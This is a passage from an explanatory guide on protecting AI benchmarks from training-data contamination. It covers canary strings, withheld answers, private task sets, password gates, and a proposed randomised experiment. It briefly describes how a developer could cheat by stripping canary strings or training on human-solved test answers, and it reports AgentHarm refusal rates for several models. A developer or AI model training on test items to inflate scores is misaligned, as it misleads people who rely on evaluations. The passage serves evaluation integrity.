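The promise is weaker when several people share one approval, as in the student's laboratory. In Weights & Biases' evaluation service, any member of a team can use a gated test, but only the administrator who requested access has to see the terms. A colleague may post a question on a blog without knowing that anyone promised not to. Teams could avoid this by showing the terms to everyone who can see the questions.

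### Marker strings

A marker string, often called a canary string, is a long random sequence that researchers put in the files of a test. AgentHarm's developers included one in their repository. It has two uses:

1. **Filtering:** A developer can search its training data for the string and remove every document that contains it.
2. **Detection:** Anyone can give a finished model the start of the string and ask it to continue. A model that reproduces the rest has almost certainly trained on text containing the string.

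The detection works because nobody could guess the string. If it has 32 characters, each with 16 possible values, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible strings.

If someone copies ten questions into a forum post without the marker string, a filter will miss the post, and a model trained on it will not learn the string from it. A model may also have learned the string from a web page that discusses the marker but contains no questions. Reproducing the string is therefore a good reason to investigate, but does not show how many answers the model has memorised. Failing to reproduce it is even less informative, because the model may have trained on copies of the questions without the string.

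Filtering also depends on the developer's cooperation. Marked files are easy to remove, but a company that wants to cheat can delete the string and keep the questions.

### Withheld answers and private questions

GAIA's test answers were still private in July 2026. Developers run their systems on the questions and submit the results to a leaderboard for scoring. A crawler that got past the gate would collect the 300 test questions but no answers for a model to memorise.

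Withholding GAIA's answers protects against accidents better than against cheating. People got 92% of the questions right, taking six minutes for the easiest and 17 for the hardest. One person could therefore answer all 300 in 30 to 85 hours, and a dishonest company could train on the results. Withholding the answers would be a stronger defence for GPQA, because few people could work them out.

It also makes independent testing harder. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, used the 165 practice questions, presumably because its researchers could not score answers to the others themselves. Its results therefore rely on questions whose answers are available to anyone who accepts GAIA's terms.

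Keeping whole questions private is even safer. AgentHarm held back 132 of its 440 tasks, and its developers never sent them to a model through a public service. They tested commercial models on these tasks through their own installation on Microsoft's cloud, which does not share what users type with the models' developers.

Humanity's Last Exam was more likely to expose its questions while they were being written, because contributors had to try each one on leading models before submitting it. The organisers rejected any question that the models answered correctly, which kept the exam difficult. But the companies running those models may have received the questions long before the dataset was gated. If the private questions went through the same process, they are less private than AgentHarm's.

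### AUTALIC's public password

A barrier meant only to stop crawlers can be minimal. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues (2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit and had trained volunteers label each one as prejudiced against autistic people or not. They protect the dataset with a publicly available password "to prevent unauthorized or automated scraping".

A person can find the password and open the files without giving a name or creating an account. An ordinary crawler can't open them because it does not read instructions and enter passwords. An AI agent that can read the instructions could probably open them as easily as a person can.

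The password is more convenient and more private for users than automatic approval on Hugging Face. But the researchers get no contact list and cannot withdraw one person's access. Rizvi and colleagues say they may require prior approval in future.

The original sentences were already on Reddit, where crawlers could have found them, so the password mainly protects the labels. A model would need to memorise the labels to inflate its test score.

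### Whether gates reduce contamination

A gate blocks ordinary crawlers, but people can still repost the questions, so it is unclear how much gating reduces contamination. The results published with these datasets are not enough to determine this.

AgentHarm reports how several models scored on both its public and its private tasks at the time of release. If later models do much better on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination may be the reason, but the comparison has to allow for any difference already present in the original scores.

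| Model | Public tasks refused | Private tasks refused | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 49.2% | −0.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.7% | 72.0% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 76.1% | 64.4% | 11.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.2% | 66.7% | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 73.5% | 11.7 |

All four Claude models refused the public tasks much more often than the private ones. The models were finished before the tasks came out, so contamination cannot explain the gap. The private set is small and may have contained fewer tasks that Claude recognised as harmful. Someone who saw the same gap in a new model, without knowing about these results, could easily accuse its developer of training on the test.

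Even a careful version of this comparison would only measure contamination in an open dataset, not how much of it a gate would have prevented. Comparing existing gated tests with open ones would not measure that either, because researchers do not decide at random which tests to gate. GAIA's maintainers added a gate after answers had leaked, so GAIA could look more contaminated than an obscure open test even if the gate works perfectly.

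A randomised experiment could answer the question. Researchers could write 60 small tests of 100 questions each, then randomly choose 20 to publish openly, 20 to put behind automatic approval and 20 to keep private. They would run existing models on all 60 tests before release. A year or two later, they would run new models, without web access, on the same tests and compare the improvements across the three groups.

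Suppose scores rose by 10 points on the private tests, 11 on the gated tests and 18 on the open ones. The 10 points would reflect better models. Contamination would have added another 8 points on the open tests but only 1 on the gated tests, so the gate would have prevented most of the contamination effect. If scores on the gated tests had risen by 17 points instead, reposting would probably have removed nearly all of the gate's protection. A different marker string in each test would help show which ones had leaked.

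The researchers should randomise whole tests, because one person who reposts a file exposes all its questions. They would also need many questions. With 2,000 in each group and scores near 50%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' scores would be about 1.6 points, and more if the questions in a test tend to leak together.

The university group could do something similar on a small scale with its 550 harmless questions. It could choose 100 at random to keep private, test current models on both parts, and then publish the other 450 behind a click-through gate. With so few private questions, the group could reliably detect only a large effect, of roughly 11 points or more. But this plan would take almost no effort, and the group cannot create a private set after it has published everything.
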